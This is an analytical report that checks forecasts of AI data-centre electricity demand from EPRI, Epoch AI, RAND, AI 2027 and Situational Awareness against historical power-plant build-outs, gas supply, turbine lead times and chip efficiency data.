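EPRI's paper starts from 10 GW of power capacity for all AI chips worldwide in 2025 and assigns half of it to the United States. It bases the 10 GW partly on a count of chips. By mid-2024, Nvidia and Google had supplied the equivalent of about 4 million H100s, which need 6 GW at 1,500 W each, and the stock was growing fast enough to need about 9 GW in 2025.

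The US share of one half is a guess that falls between two quite different figures. The United States accounts for 45% of the electricity used by all data centres, but 75% of the computing power in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues. That dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total and may miss many Chinese systems.

The paper estimates AI power capacity in 2030 in several ways. Installed AI computing power had been growing 2.3× a year. If that continues, AI will need 64% more electrical capacity each year, after allowing for more efficient chips, and 120 GW by 2030. If chip production grows by 70% a year instead, the total is 140 GW. Investment by the largest cloud companies rose about 40% in 2025, and continuing at that rate would pay for roughly 100 GW. But if investment grows by only 5% a year, as Bloomberg Intelligence forecast, the total would be 60 GW. The headline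 figures of over 100 GW worldwide and over 50 GW in the United States therefore depend on rapid growth continuing. Fifty gigawatts is about 4% of US generating capacity and 10% of average output.

Growing from 5 GW to 50 GW in five years means growing 58% a year, which would put the United States at about 20 GW at the end of 2027. Epoch AI's later guide to data centres projects 20–30 GW by then, so its near-term projection has, if anything, risen.

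EPRI's latest forecasts for all American data centres are also roughly 60% higher than those of two years earlier, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. Data centres now use about 4.5% of US electricity, or 23 GW on average. Doubling their share would add at least another 23 GW. This is broadly compatible with Epoch AI's extra 45 GW of AI capacity, because data centres draw well below their full capacity on average.

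### Why RAND's total is three times higher

RAND's January 2025 extrapolation starts with 10.7 GW of AI data-centre capacity worldwide and, according to EPRI, applies growth of 70% a year. That rate is the middle of the 30–100% range for growth in chip production in Epoch AI's feasibility study. RAND projects a total of 68 GW in 2027 and 327 GW in 2030. The 2027 figure is slightly higher than AI 2027's figure for the end of that year.

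Five years of 70% growth turns 10 GW into about 140 GW, so it is surprising that RAND gets more than twice as much from nearly the same start. The dates seem to explain most of this. RAND's path already stands at about 21 GW at the end of 2025. If RAND's later totals also refer to the end of the year, its 2030 figure includes growth during 2030 itself. The spending calculation in EPRI's paper stops at the end of 2029, when RAND's path would be at about 194 GW. The whole gap then breaks down as follows:

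one more year of growth: 327 ÷ 194 ≈ 1.7

faster growth up to 2027: 194 ÷ 140 ≈ 1.4

Epoch AI's choice of a round figure below its 140 GW route: 140 ÷ 100 = 1.4

Multiplied together, these give 3.3. The two organisations therefore disagree less about the speed of growth than their totals suggest.

The available estimates for 2025 and 2026 fit RAND's path better than Epoch AI's. The researcher Alex de Vries-Gao calculated from the output of AI chip packaging factories that demand could reach 23 GW by the end of 2025, according to w.media's *Measuring AI’s power appetite ‘bottom-up’*. Gartner forecasts that AI servers will draw an average of 20 GW in 2026, which implies about 28 GW of capacity if the hardware runs at 70% of its rated power. RAND's path reaches 28 GW in mid-2026, when Epoch AI's would be at 20–22 GW. However, Gartner's figure is a forecast, and the 70% is a rough average.

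Good agreement in the early years is weak evidence for RAND's 2030 figure, because most of the growth RAND projects comes at the end. Starting from 21 GW at the end of 2025, growth of 30% a year would give about 80 GW in 2030, and growth of 100% would give more than 650 GW. Both rates lie within the range that Epoch AI gave for chip production. Recent growth lends RAND's projection some support, since it was faster than 70% a year. According to figures cited by ITU, American AI data centres went from 0.4 GW in 2020 to 4.3 GW in 2023, more than doubling each year on average.

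### How the totals compare with the records

The table compares each projection with the fastest build-out on record in the same territory, in average gigawatts. The US record is the 2002 gas boom (28–52 GW), and the world record is the estimate for 2025 (150–190 GW). The table gives two ratios for each projection, one for its average year and one for its final year, when exponential growth requires the most construction. The bottom row assumes that half of RAND's total is in the United States, the share Epoch AI uses.

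| Projection | Average addition (GW per year) | Addition in the last year (GW) | Record ratio, average year | Record ratio, last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, United States, 5 to 50 GW in five years | 9 | 18 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.4–0.7 |
| Epoch AI, world, 10 to 100 GW in five years | 18 | 37 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| RAND, world, 21 to 68 GW, 2026–2027 | 24 | 30 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2 |
| RAND, world, 68 to 327 GW, 2028–2030 | 86 | 133 | 0.5–0.6 | 0.7–0.9 |
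| RAND, half of the world total, 2028–2030 | 43 | 67 | 0.8–1.5 | 1.3–2.4 |

These ratios count AI capacity at its full rated power. Epoch AI's more recent method does the same, and multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover everything around them. If average power use were 70% of the rating, all the ratios would fall by 30%.

Epoch AI's projection for the United States is within precedent even when compared with a longer period of construction. According to Epoch AI, the country added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010, or 25 GW a year. Each year's additions could supply 12–23 GW of average output, more than the 9 GW a year that AI would need.

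Recent American construction leaves a much smaller margin. The plants completed in 2025 can supply 11–13 GW on average. An AI fleet growing by 9 GW a year would take most of that, leaving 2–4 GW for all other demand growth and for replacing old plants. By the last year, 18 GW of new AI capacity would require about 1.5 times what developers added in 2025, and close to everything they planned for 2026.

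The plants that China alone added in 2024 and 2025 can supply an average of 103–134 GW for each of those years, more than the 86 GW a year that RAND's figures require worldwide from 2028 to 2030. But over those three years, the AI fleet would need an average of about half of the world's additions in a record year. Its share would rise from 25–31% in 2028 to 70–90% in 2030, leaving 10–30% of those additions for all other users of electricity.

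Meeting this demand would be harder if the chips were concentrated in the United States. With half of RAND's total, the country would need to add an average of 43 GW a year for three years. That is more than three times what its developers added in 2025 and about as much as they added in 2002 alone. In 2030 it would need to add 67 GW, which exceeds even the upper estimate for 2002. With a 75% share, as in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, the average would be 65 GW a year and the record ratio would be 1.2–2.3.

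RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) names permitting delays, slow grid connections and a shortage of transmission lines as obstacles to bringing new capacity online fast enough. American companies could respond by building data centers abroad. RAND warned in 2025 that this could weaken the US lead in computing and make AI technology easier to steal. Building abroad would also reduce how much electricity the United States has to add, without changing the world total.

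## AI 2027: power demand through the end of 2027

AI 2027 forecasts that the world's AI data centres will need 62 GW at the end of 2027, up from 9 GW three years earlier. More than half of that increase, 33 GW, comes in the last year. This is about a fifth of the record for electricity supply added worldwide in a year. The American share of the 33 GW is less than the gas boom of 2002 could supply, but about twice what US developers completed in 2025. The number of AI chips has so far matched the forecast closely, but each chip needs much more power than the forecast assumed.

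### How the forecast gets to 62 GW

Dean estimates how much computing power chip factories will produce each year and how many watts it will need, including power for cooling and other equipment. Dean gives the stock of chips and the total power as of the end of each year.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100e produced during the year (millions) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
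| H100e in stock (millions) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Watts per H100e | 1,300 | 1,000 | 750 | 700 | 550 |
| AI data centres worldwide (GW) | 5 | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

The last step follows directly from the production figure:

60 million H100e × 550 W = 33 GW

29 GW + 33 GW = 62 GW.

In earlier years the total rises by less than this method would give, because old chips drop out of the stock. Chips made in 2026 would need 17.5 GW, but the total rises by only 14 GW that year. Dean assumes chips last about four years, so those made in 2023 should drop out during 2027. The 2027 stock still includes them, and removing them would lower the total by about 2.6 GW.

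The 60 million H100e depend on how many chips factories make and how much each can do. In 2027 factories produce AI chips with the combined area of 25 million H100s, and each unit of area does 2.4 times as much computing as on an H100:

25 million × 2.4 = 60 million H100e.

Dean expected two things to limit the chip area: advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory in one component, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, planned to expand packaging 1.6× a year, and the memory maker SK Hynix projected the same growth in demand. Dean expected both industries to double their capacity every year instead. He divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, which leaves about 1.65× a year. He expected silicon wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into chips, to become the main limit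 only after 2027, when growth would slow to about 1.25× a year.

Dean extends a historical trend of 1.35× a year in computing performance per unit of chip area, which would give 2.2 times the H100's level in 2027. He raises this to 2.4 because AI companies in the scenario automate the design of specialised chips. Without that increase, 2027 production would be 55 million H100e and the added power demand about 30 GW, so the chip forecast depends very little on the scenario's rapid AI progress.

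Memory is a bigger risk to the forecast. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory that it expects to last through at least the end of 2027. Dean had already treated memory as a limit, but a shortage makes production less likely to exceed the manufacturers' own plans.

The fall in watts per H100e comes from three generations of Nvidia chips. Dean puts the peak draw of an H100 in a data centre at 1,000 W. Its successor, the B200, draws 1,700 W and does 2.5 times as much computing, or 680 W per H100e. For the Rubin chips of 2027, he projects 3,300 W and six times the computing of an H100, or 550 W per H100e. The Rubin figure assumes a 25% gain in efficiency over the B200. If the chips made in 2027 were no more efficient than those made in 2026, the year's production would need 42 GW instead of 33 GW.

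### The leading company and China's development zone

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional stand-in for whichever real AI company is ahead. In late 2025, OpenBrain has 2.5 million H100 equivalents and 2 GW of power, spread over linked campuses across the United States. It is building enough to at least double this during 2026. By the end of 2027, it uses 15–20% of the world's AI computing power and draws about 10 GW.

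If OpenBrain reaches 4 GW at the end of 2026, it has to add another 6 GW in 2027, about half of what all the plants completed in the United States in 2025 can supply on average.

The Chinese government creates a development zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant for China's leading AI company and directs most of the country's new AI chips there. The zone has 2 million H100e and draws 2 GW in February 2027. By August it has 5 million and draws 4 GW, about four times as much as Colossus 2, which Epoch AI expected to have 1.4 million H100e in 2026.

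Adding 2 GW in six months is a rate of 4 GW a year, more than three times the average output that the Three Gorges Dam gained each year while its turbines were starting up. In AI 2027, the zone takes this electricity from an existing plant instead of a new one. The zone's power capacity is in place by mid-2026, at least a year before China can get enough chips to use it all. Other customers would lose up to 4 GW, about 3% of the average output of the plants China added in 2025.

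### Checking the American total

Dean puts AI power demand in the United States at about 50 GW at the end of 2027, or 81% of the table's 62 GW. Kokotajlo and colleagues give a lower share in the main scenario, where American companies have 70% of the world's AI computing power in August 2027. An AI Futures Project note to one of the scenario's two endings gives the same share for the United States as a whole. Seventy per cent of 62 GW is about 43 GW.

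The supplement's list of chip owners suggests a higher figure. Microsoft, Google and Amazon each have 18% of the world's AI computing power, Meta and xAI 9% each, other American owners 9%, and the leading AI company 6% in its own data centres. Together they have 87%, or 54 GW. But American companies also have data centres abroad, so not all of that power is necessarily used in the United States. A range of 43–50 GW covers both the scenario's share and Dean's stated total.

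Dean expects US nameplate capacity to grow by 70 GW, from 1,280 to 1,350 GW, by the end of 2027, and calculates that AI will then need around 3.5% of that 1,350 GW. If American AI data centres accounted for 70–81% of the world's AI power demand throughout, their demand would grow by 37–43 GW between the end of 2024 and the end of 2027.

The new plants could meet that demand only if they ran at 53–61% of their capacity on average. With the same mix of plants that American developers completed in 2025, 70 GW of new capacity would supply an average of only 20–24 GW, and AI would need about one and a half to two times as much. The difference would have to come from running existing plants more or from building more than Dean assumed.

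US capacity is already above his figure for 2027, at 1,400 GW in the American Public Power Association's 2026 count. Part of that gap must come from different counting methods, because developers added only 53 GW in 2025, including batteries.

### The 100 million chips belong to the whole world

In Dean's forecast, the world's entire stock at the end of 2027 is 100 million H100e. The leading company, OpenBrain, averages 12 million in the third quarter and 15 million in the fourth. In a note on the events of September 2027, the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, attributes the 100 million to "the project", which a reader could easily take to mean OpenBrain alone. Attributing the world's stock to OpenBrain would raise its power demand from 10 GW to about 60 GW.

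The note appears to contain a real error, because its calculation uses all 100 million chips. It has OpenBrain complete a training run of 4 × 10²⁸ operations in about three weeks on a large part of its cluster. With 12 million H100e at the same 40% utilisation, the run would take

4 × 10²⁸ ÷ (12 million × 10¹⁵ × 40%) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days,

even if the company used every chip it had. Dean's own figure for the training run that begins in August 2027 is 10²⁸ operations over about four months, on a fifth of the company's chips.

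### Within national records, far beyond earlier data-centre growth

If the American share stays at 70–81%, the United States accounts for 23–27 GW of the 33 GW that AI data centres add in 2027. The table compares these additions with the average output of new power plants.

| AI 2027's addition in 2027 | New supply used for comparison | Average output of that supply (GW) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
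| World, 33 GW | World, 2025 (record, estimated) | 150–190 | 0.2 |
| World, 33 GW | China alone, 2025 (record) | 119–158 | 0.2–0.3 |
| United States, 23–27 GW | United States, 2002 (record) | 28–52 | 0.4–1.0 |
| United States, 23–27 GW | United States, 2025 | 11–13 | 1.8–2.5 |
| United States, 23–27 GW | United States, plans for 2026 | 17–20 | 1.2–1.6 |

Neither addition exceeds its record. In 2025, China alone added at least three times the supply needed to meet the whole world's new AI demand in the scenario. The American addition is closer to its record, just below the low estimate for 2002. If that estimate is right, AI would leave almost nothing for other customers. The country would also have to return to a pace it hasn't reached in more than twenty years.

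The forecast exceeds any growth in data-centre demand before AI. At 70% of their rated power, the data centres added worldwide in 2027 would draw 23 GW on average. Gartner estimates that conventional servers used 193 TWh in 2025, and that cooling and other infrastructure used 159 TWh across all data centres, including those with AI servers. Conventional data centres therefore used at most 352 TWh, or 40 GW on average. More than half of that load would have had to be added in a single year to match the scenario's growth in 2027.

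The contrast is greater in the United States. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026), Gartner expects American data centres to use 204 TWh in 2026, including about 68 TWh in dedicated AI data centres. The other data centres would use 136 TWh, an average load of 15.5 GW. The capacity added in the United States in one year of AI 2027 would draw more than that, 16–19 GW at 70% use.

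### The chips are on schedule but need more power

Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. It estimates that the equivalent of 16 million were operating, assuming chips come into use three months after they are sold. Dean's April 2025 forecast of 18 million lies between the two.

The power figures are further apart, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database uses each chip's rated power and leaves out servers, networking and cooling. The figure of over 10 GW in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) probably uses the same measure. Multiplying by 2.5 to cover whole data centres, Epoch AI gets about 30 GW for all AI chips sold by the end of 2025, twice Dean's 15 GW.

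| World AI fleet in 2025 | GW |
|---|---|
| Dean's forecast, whole data centres at peak, end of year | 15 |
| Epoch AI, rated power of the chips alone, all chips sold | 12 |
| Epoch AI, whole data centres at peak, all chips sold | 30 |
| The same for the 16 million H100e in operation | 24 |
| Average draw of those data centres at 60–80% of capacity | 14–19 |
| Gartner, AI servers without cooling, average over the year | 11 |

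The 60–80% figure comes from Epoch AI, which cites idle time and maintenance. Dean's 15 GW is therefore a good estimate of the average draw of the chips in operation. However, he presents it as the power data centres require, based on their chips' peak draw, and by that measure it is 9–15 GW too low.

Most of the gap comes from the watts per chip. Epoch AI's estimate works out at 1,500 W per H100e, 1.8 times Dean's figure of about 830 W. The two already differ on the H100 itself, for which Dean uses 1,000 W and Epoch AI's feasibility study uses 1,700 W. The multiplier of 2.5 is also uncertain, because it comes from one type of Nvidia server. The chip sales database gives a rougher factor of two, which would put the total at 24 GW instead of 30 GW.

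OpenAI's figures show the same pattern. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW a year later. That is close to OpenBrain's 2 GW, but it supported only 1.7 million H100e, compared with OpenBrain's 2.5 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* adds that the 1.9 GW most likely covers only computing equipment. To include cooling and other losses, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives a usual multiplier of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. With those multipliers, OpenAI's data centres needed 2.3–2.7 GW.

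### Where the path stands in 2026

By mid-2026, the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks had a combined capacity of 20.4 GW. The global total must have been higher, because those sites are only part of the AI fleet. Dean's path for the whole world was at about 22 GW by then.

Gartner's forecast for all of 2026 also puts the world ahead of Dean's path. It projects an average draw of 20 GW for AI servers, or 24–28 GW after adding cooling at the same factors of 1.2–1.4. If data centres draw 70% of their capacity, AI would need an average of 34–40 GW of capacity over the year, compared with 22 GW on Dean's path. Gartner's totals for all data centres, an average draw of 64.5 GW against 132 GW of power demand, imply a rate of about 49% instead of 70%. At that rate, AI would need about 49–57 GW of capacity.

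The IEA measures the electricity consumption of whole data centres instead of AI servers alone. According to *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026), the agency estimates this from equipment shipments and assumptions about how heavily the equipment runs. The IEA finds that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Gartner puts the growth of AI servers at 84%, and Dean's power total grows by 67% in the same year.

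The two forecasts diverge after that. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their consumption between 2025 and 2030, an average of about 25% a year, whereas Dean's total more than quadruples in two years. The IEA acknowledges that investment is booming but thinks shortages throughout the supply chain have made faster near-term growth less likely. However, its satellite data show that the capacity of large sites designed for AI more than tripled in 18 months, or about 2.1× a year, which is close to the growth rate in Dean's forecast.

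Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3× a year since 2022. Growth of 2.2× a year would be enough to go from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 100 million two years later. The forecast could therefore still be met if growth slowed considerably, though perhaps not if it slowed as much as the IEA expects.

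In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, likewise finds that computing power grew mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Its best guess is that no company had trained a model with much more computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but it is very unsure because companies disclose so little. AI progress as a whole moved at about 65% of the predicted speed.

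That overall score gives computing power limited weight. The AI Futures Project prefers to average by category because it considers computing power less central to judging AI progress. Seven of the fifteen quantitative predictions are about computing power, and when the project counts every prediction equally, the average rises to 75% and the median to 84%. The compute predictions are the relevant ones for electricity demand, and Epoch AI's independent chip counts support their favourable grade.

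If the number of chips stays on schedule, however, the power forecast is probably too low. At 1.8 times Dean's watts per H100e, 100 million H100e would need about 112 GW, with 59 GW of that added in 2027. The global record ratio would still be only 0.3–0.4. The United States would add 42–48 GW, for a record ratio of 0.8–1.7, so it might have to exceed its 2002 record. The 62 GW forecast could still prove accurate if there were only about 56 million H100e.

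The share of chips in the United States could matter just as much. Gartner expects dedicated American AI data centres to use 68 TWh in 2026, which is 39% of its world figure for AI servers, though the two categories don't match exactly. At 39%, the United States would need 24 GW of Dean's 62 GW, in line with Epoch AI's projection of 20–30 GW for late 2027. Even with the higher watts per chip, the United States would then add 23 GW in 2027, which is within the 2002 record.

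## Situational Awareness: the 100-gigawatt cluster and the total behind it

Aschenbrenner expects the largest AI cluster to need 100 GW in 2030, and all the AI chips in the world to use as much electricity as the United States produces. To supply the cluster, American developers would have to add roughly as much power in each of 2029 and 2030 as they did in 2002, their record year. Supplying all the chips would take slightly more new power each year than the whole world added in 2025. His figures for 2026 were close to right. The 10 GW cluster he predicts for 2028 will probably come late, because the largest campus announced so far should reach only about 8 GW by 2031.

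### One cluster, and all the chips in the world

The first of two tables in the *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* section of *Situational Awareness* starts from the cluster OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. Training compute had been growing about tenfold every two years, and Aschenbrenner extends that trend to 2030.

| Largest training cluster | H100e | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | 10 MW | $500 million |
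| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW | billions |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | tens of billions |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | over $1 trillion |

The power column is the number of chips multiplied by 1 kW. Running all year, the 2030 cluster would use 876 TWh, or 21% of the 4,250 TWh that Aschenbrenner gives for annual US electricity production. Its owner would also use it for experiments, failed runs and other models, so 100 GW is not strictly the power of one training run.

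The second table covers AI chips worldwide, including those that serve users and those in competitors' clusters. Here Aschenbrenner assumes slower growth, with investment doubling each year. He gives the power as a percentage of US electricity production only to convey scale, and notes in a footnote that not all of these chips will be in the United States. The last column below converts the percentage to average gigawatts.

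| All AI worldwide | Investment in the year | H100e shipped in the year | Power as a share of US production | Average GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10 |
| 2026 | $500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | 24 |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% | 97 |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% | 485 |

The largest cluster would account for 4% of the world total in 2026, 10% in 2028 and 21% in 2030. Aschenbrenner expects this concentration because a few leading companies may come to buy most of the chips.

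Aschenbrenner's total for 2030 may be too low on his own assumptions. His percentages match the power needed by only the chips shipped in each year. For 2028, 100 million chips at 1 kW each need 100 GW, which is about the 20% of US electricity production he gives. He doesn't say what happens to chips from earlier years. If chips last four years, as Dean assumes for AI 2027, those in use in 2030 would need about 850 GW. The comparisons below use 485 GW, the figure in the table.

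### The yearly additions against the records

Most of the construction falls in the last two years:

cluster: (100 − 10) ÷ 2 = 45 GW a year

all AI worldwide: (4,250 − 850) ÷ 2 = 1,700 TWh a year, or 194 GW.

With steady exponential growth, the cluster would grow by 68 GW during 2030 and the world total by 268 GW. The table compares these increases with the average output of the plants built in each record year. The last row assumes that half of the world's AI chips are in the United States, the share that Epoch AI uses.

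| Forecast | Build-out used for comparison (average GW) | Record ratio, average of 2029 and 2030 | Record ratio, 2030 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | United States, 2002 (28–52) | 0.9–1.6 | 1.3–2.4 |
| Cluster | United States, 2025 (11–13) | 3.5–4.1 | 5.3–6.2 |
| Cluster | China, 2025 (119–158) | 0.3–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Cluster | World, 2025 (150–190) | 0.2–0.3 | 0.4–0.5 |
| All AI worldwide | World, 2025 (150–190) | 1.0–1.3 | 1.4–1.8 |
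| All AI worldwide | China, 2025 (119–158) | 1.2–1.6 | 1.7–2.3 |
| Half of all AI, in the United States | United States, 2002 (28–52) | 1.9–3.5 | 2.6–4.8 |

China has already built fast enough to supply the 100 GW cluster with more than half of its new power left over. The United States came close once, in 2002. Aschenbrenner wants to run the cluster on gas plants that operate almost continuously, so the upper figure for 2002 is the fair comparison. The cluster's added demand would then be 0.9 times the power added that year on average, and 1.3 times in 2030. But the cluster would take nearly all of a record build-out two years in a row, while the rest of the American AI industry was also growing.

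The world total exceeds the world record, though not by much in an average year. If data centres draw 70% of their rated power, the total falls slightly below the record on average and roughly matches or exceeds it in 2030. Counting chips from earlier years would raise the average ratio by a factor of about 1.7. Reading the second table as a forecast of American load would give a much higher ratio, 3.7–6.9 times the 2002 record.

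Building the cluster at a single location would have no precedent. Adding 45 GW a year would be 36 times as fast as the Three Gorges Dam gained average output while its turbines were starting up. Aschenbrenner says a key uncertainty is whether training can be spread over many places, and notes that 100 locations would make the task much easier. Each would need 1 GW, about the size of the largest sites operating in 2026.

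Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI doesn't depend on the trillion-dollar, 100 GW cluster. He thinks AGI will probably need a cluster costing $100 billion or less, and that the larger one would be used for superintelligence, or for AGI if it turns out to be harder than expected. A 10 GW cluster in 2028 would mean adding 4.5 GW a year, at most a sixth of what American developers added in 2002.

### How many watts per chip?

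The cluster's 100 GW figure assumes 1 kW per H100e. Dean's forecast for AI 2027 also reaches 100 million H100e, but with only about 60 GW, or about 0.6 kW each. Epoch AI publishes the power and computing capacity of the largest sites, so both assumptions can be checked against real data centres. The figures below are from late November 2026. IT power covers the computing equipment but not cooling.

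| Site | Users | IT power (MW) | H100e | IT watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 845 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1,268 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 809 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 878 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 827 |

New Carlisle is an Amazon data centre, and Amazon uses its own Trainium chips, which would explain why the site needs so much more power for the same computing. The average across all five sites is 911 W. Cooling and other losses add 20–40%, bringing the total to 1.1–1.3 kW. Aschenbrenner's 1 kW was therefore a good estimate for 2026, though slightly low.

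It is probably too high for 2030, because new chips keep getting more efficient. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while its *AI data centers* puts the doubling time for the power record at ten months. At those rates, the power needed per H100e at the largest sites falls by about 30% a year. Plans for 2028 also suggest a decline. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should then have 3.7 million H100e and 1,632 MW of IT power, or 440 W per H100e. With cooling, that is about 530 W, almost exactly Dean's figure for 2027. The computing and power estimates for Hyperion date from different months, so the match may be partly coincidence.

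A cluster of 100 million H100e would need 55 GW at Dean's 550 W per H100e, and 150 GW at 1,500 W, Epoch AI's average for all chips sold through 2025. The record ratio against 2002 is 0.5–0.9 at 55 GW and 1.3–2.4 at 150 GW, so the choice of chips alone can determine whether the cluster would need an unprecedented American build-out.

Aschenbrenner answers that developers would use efficiency gains to do more computing instead of saving power. That is plausible as long as power is the limit, but they also have to pay for the chips. In his first table, the cost per gigawatt falls from $50 billion in 2022 to about $10 billion in 2030, because he assumes that computing per dollar improves by 35% a year while computing per watt stays the same. Bye estimates in *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* that a 1 GW data centre costs about $30 billion, two thirds of it for chips. At that price,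 $1 trillion buys 33 GW, and a 100 GW cluster costs $3 trillion.

### Is there enough gas?

Aschenbrenner says power is probably the largest supply-side constraint. He proposes natural gas as the solution and goes through each step from the gas in the ground to the finished power plant.

The gas itself is the firmest part of the argument. The Marcellus and Utica shale around Pennsylvania was producing about 36 billion cubic feet a day, which Situational Awareness converts to just under 150 GW with simple generators or 250 GW with combined-cycle plants. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust heat of its gas turbine to drive a second, steam turbine. A cubic foot of gas contains about 0.3 kWh of heat, so these figures correspond to efficiencies of roughly 33% and 55%, both reasonable. At the average of 0.13 kWh of electricity per cubic foot that Aschenbrenner uses elsewhere, the cluster needs

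100 million kW × 24 hours ÷ 0.13 ≈ 18 billion cubic feet a day,

about half of what the region produces. Other customers already use that gas, so producers would have to drill for more.

*Situational Awareness* estimates that supplying 100 GW from natural gas would take about 1,200 new wells, each producing 0.01 billion cubic feet a day. By the paper's own numbers, their combined 12 billion cubic feet a day would support only 50 GW with generators or 83 GW with combined-cycle plants, so 100 GW would take between 1,440 and 2,400 wells. A drilling rig completes about three wells a month, so 40 extra rigs would need 12–20 months instead of the ten the paper calculates. This is a minor problem, because the Marcellus had about 80 rigs as recently as 2019, twice as many as when the paper was written.

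His estimate of the drilling needed to maintain production afterwards contains a larger mistake. He assumes that a well yields 20 billion cubic feet over its lifetime and concludes that two new wells a month would replace the gas the cluster burns. Two such wells would supply less than 10 GW for a month. The 100 GW cluster would burn the lifetime output of 22–36 wells each month, and replacing them would take 7–12 rigs instead of one. Shale wells produce most at the start and then decline quickly, so drillers would have to drill even more in the first years. Even so, the number of rigs needed is no more than the region has had before. The calculation also leaves out pipelines, which matter less if the data centres are near the wells.

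The step Aschenbrenner himself calls harder is building enough turbines and generators. He expects it to cost about $100 billion for 100 GW, based on less than $1,000 per kilowatt. Recent projects cost two to four times that:

- A planned gas plant in southern Ohio will have 9.2 GW for $33 billion, according to WCPO's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*. That is about $3,600 per kilowatt.
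- Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar gas generators in a $3.4 billion deal, as Stan (2026), in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*, relays from the Financial Times. That is $2,000 per kilowatt.
- Bye cites an Epoch AI estimate of $3.5 billion for a gas plant large enough to run a 1 GW data centre.

The plants for the cluster would therefore cost $200–360 billion. This is a lot more than $100 billion, but probably not enough to stop the project, since the cluster would cost at least $1 trillion. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, argues that companies willing to pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too.

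Time is the more serious difficulty. Aschenbrenner allows about two years for a combined-cycle plant and less for generators. Bye reports that gas plants with carbon capture take at least three years, a figure from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and that other large plants take five years or more. The 3.6 GW West County Energy Center in Florida took five years from its permit, and Bye found only one other American gas plant of that size from the past 25 years. Developers can shorten the wait by building many smaller plants at once, as they did in the United States in 2002, but only if manufacturers can deliver the turbines. According to Dubach, lead times for the largest turbines had reached six years by May 2026, and manufacturers had sold their production through 2027. A turbine ordered in late 2026 with a six-year wait would arrive two years after the 100 GW cluster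 is supposed to be running.

Smaller machines can avoid this queue. Ostrovsky notes that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. Adding the 45 GW the cluster would need each year would take more than 300 such projects annually.

Aschenbrenner describes the barriers to a large American build-out as entirely self-made, citing climate commitments, slow permits and environmental reviews. Researchers Bye interviewed agree that permitting is the main reason the United States doesn't build power plants faster. The queue for turbines is a separate obstacle that faster permitting wouldn't remove.

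Aschenbrenner was right that companies would turn to gas despite their climate commitments. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of gas capacity that developers plan to build for data centres, and another 200 GW of new fossil-fuel plants for the grid. Renewables would supply less than 20% of the energy in current plans for dedicated data-centre power by 2032. The planned gas plants exceed what the 100 GW cluster needs, but developers expected to finish only 6.3 GW of gas plants in the whole United States in 2026. The cluster would require about 50 GW of new gas capacity a year if each plant is available 90% of the time.

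Existing plants could cover part of the demand. According to Ostrovsky, data centres could free up 76 GW of grid capacity by partly shutting down when other demand peaks, which would cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%. That is most of the cluster's 100 GW. Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy, and a training run that needs all its chips at once is poorly suited to it.

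### "Tens of percent" and what the tables require

At the start of the chapter, Aschenbrenner says that US electricity production will grow by tens of percent before the end of the decade. The 100 GW cluster alone would need about 20% of what the US produced when he wrote. If half of the world's AI chips were in the United States, American AI would need 243 GW in 2030, or 50% of that production. "Tens of percent" is accurate in both cases. It would understate the growth only if nearly all the chips went to the United States, which would mean doubling production.

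Growth of 20% from 2024 to 2030 is about 3% a year, and growth of 50% is 7% a year. US generation had grown by barely 5% in the decade before Situational Awareness was published, although the paper points out that this figure understates construction because some new plants replaced old ones. Utilities expected growth of 4.7% over the following five years. China's generation grew by 6.7% in 2024, so a 50% rise in six years has a precedent outside the US.

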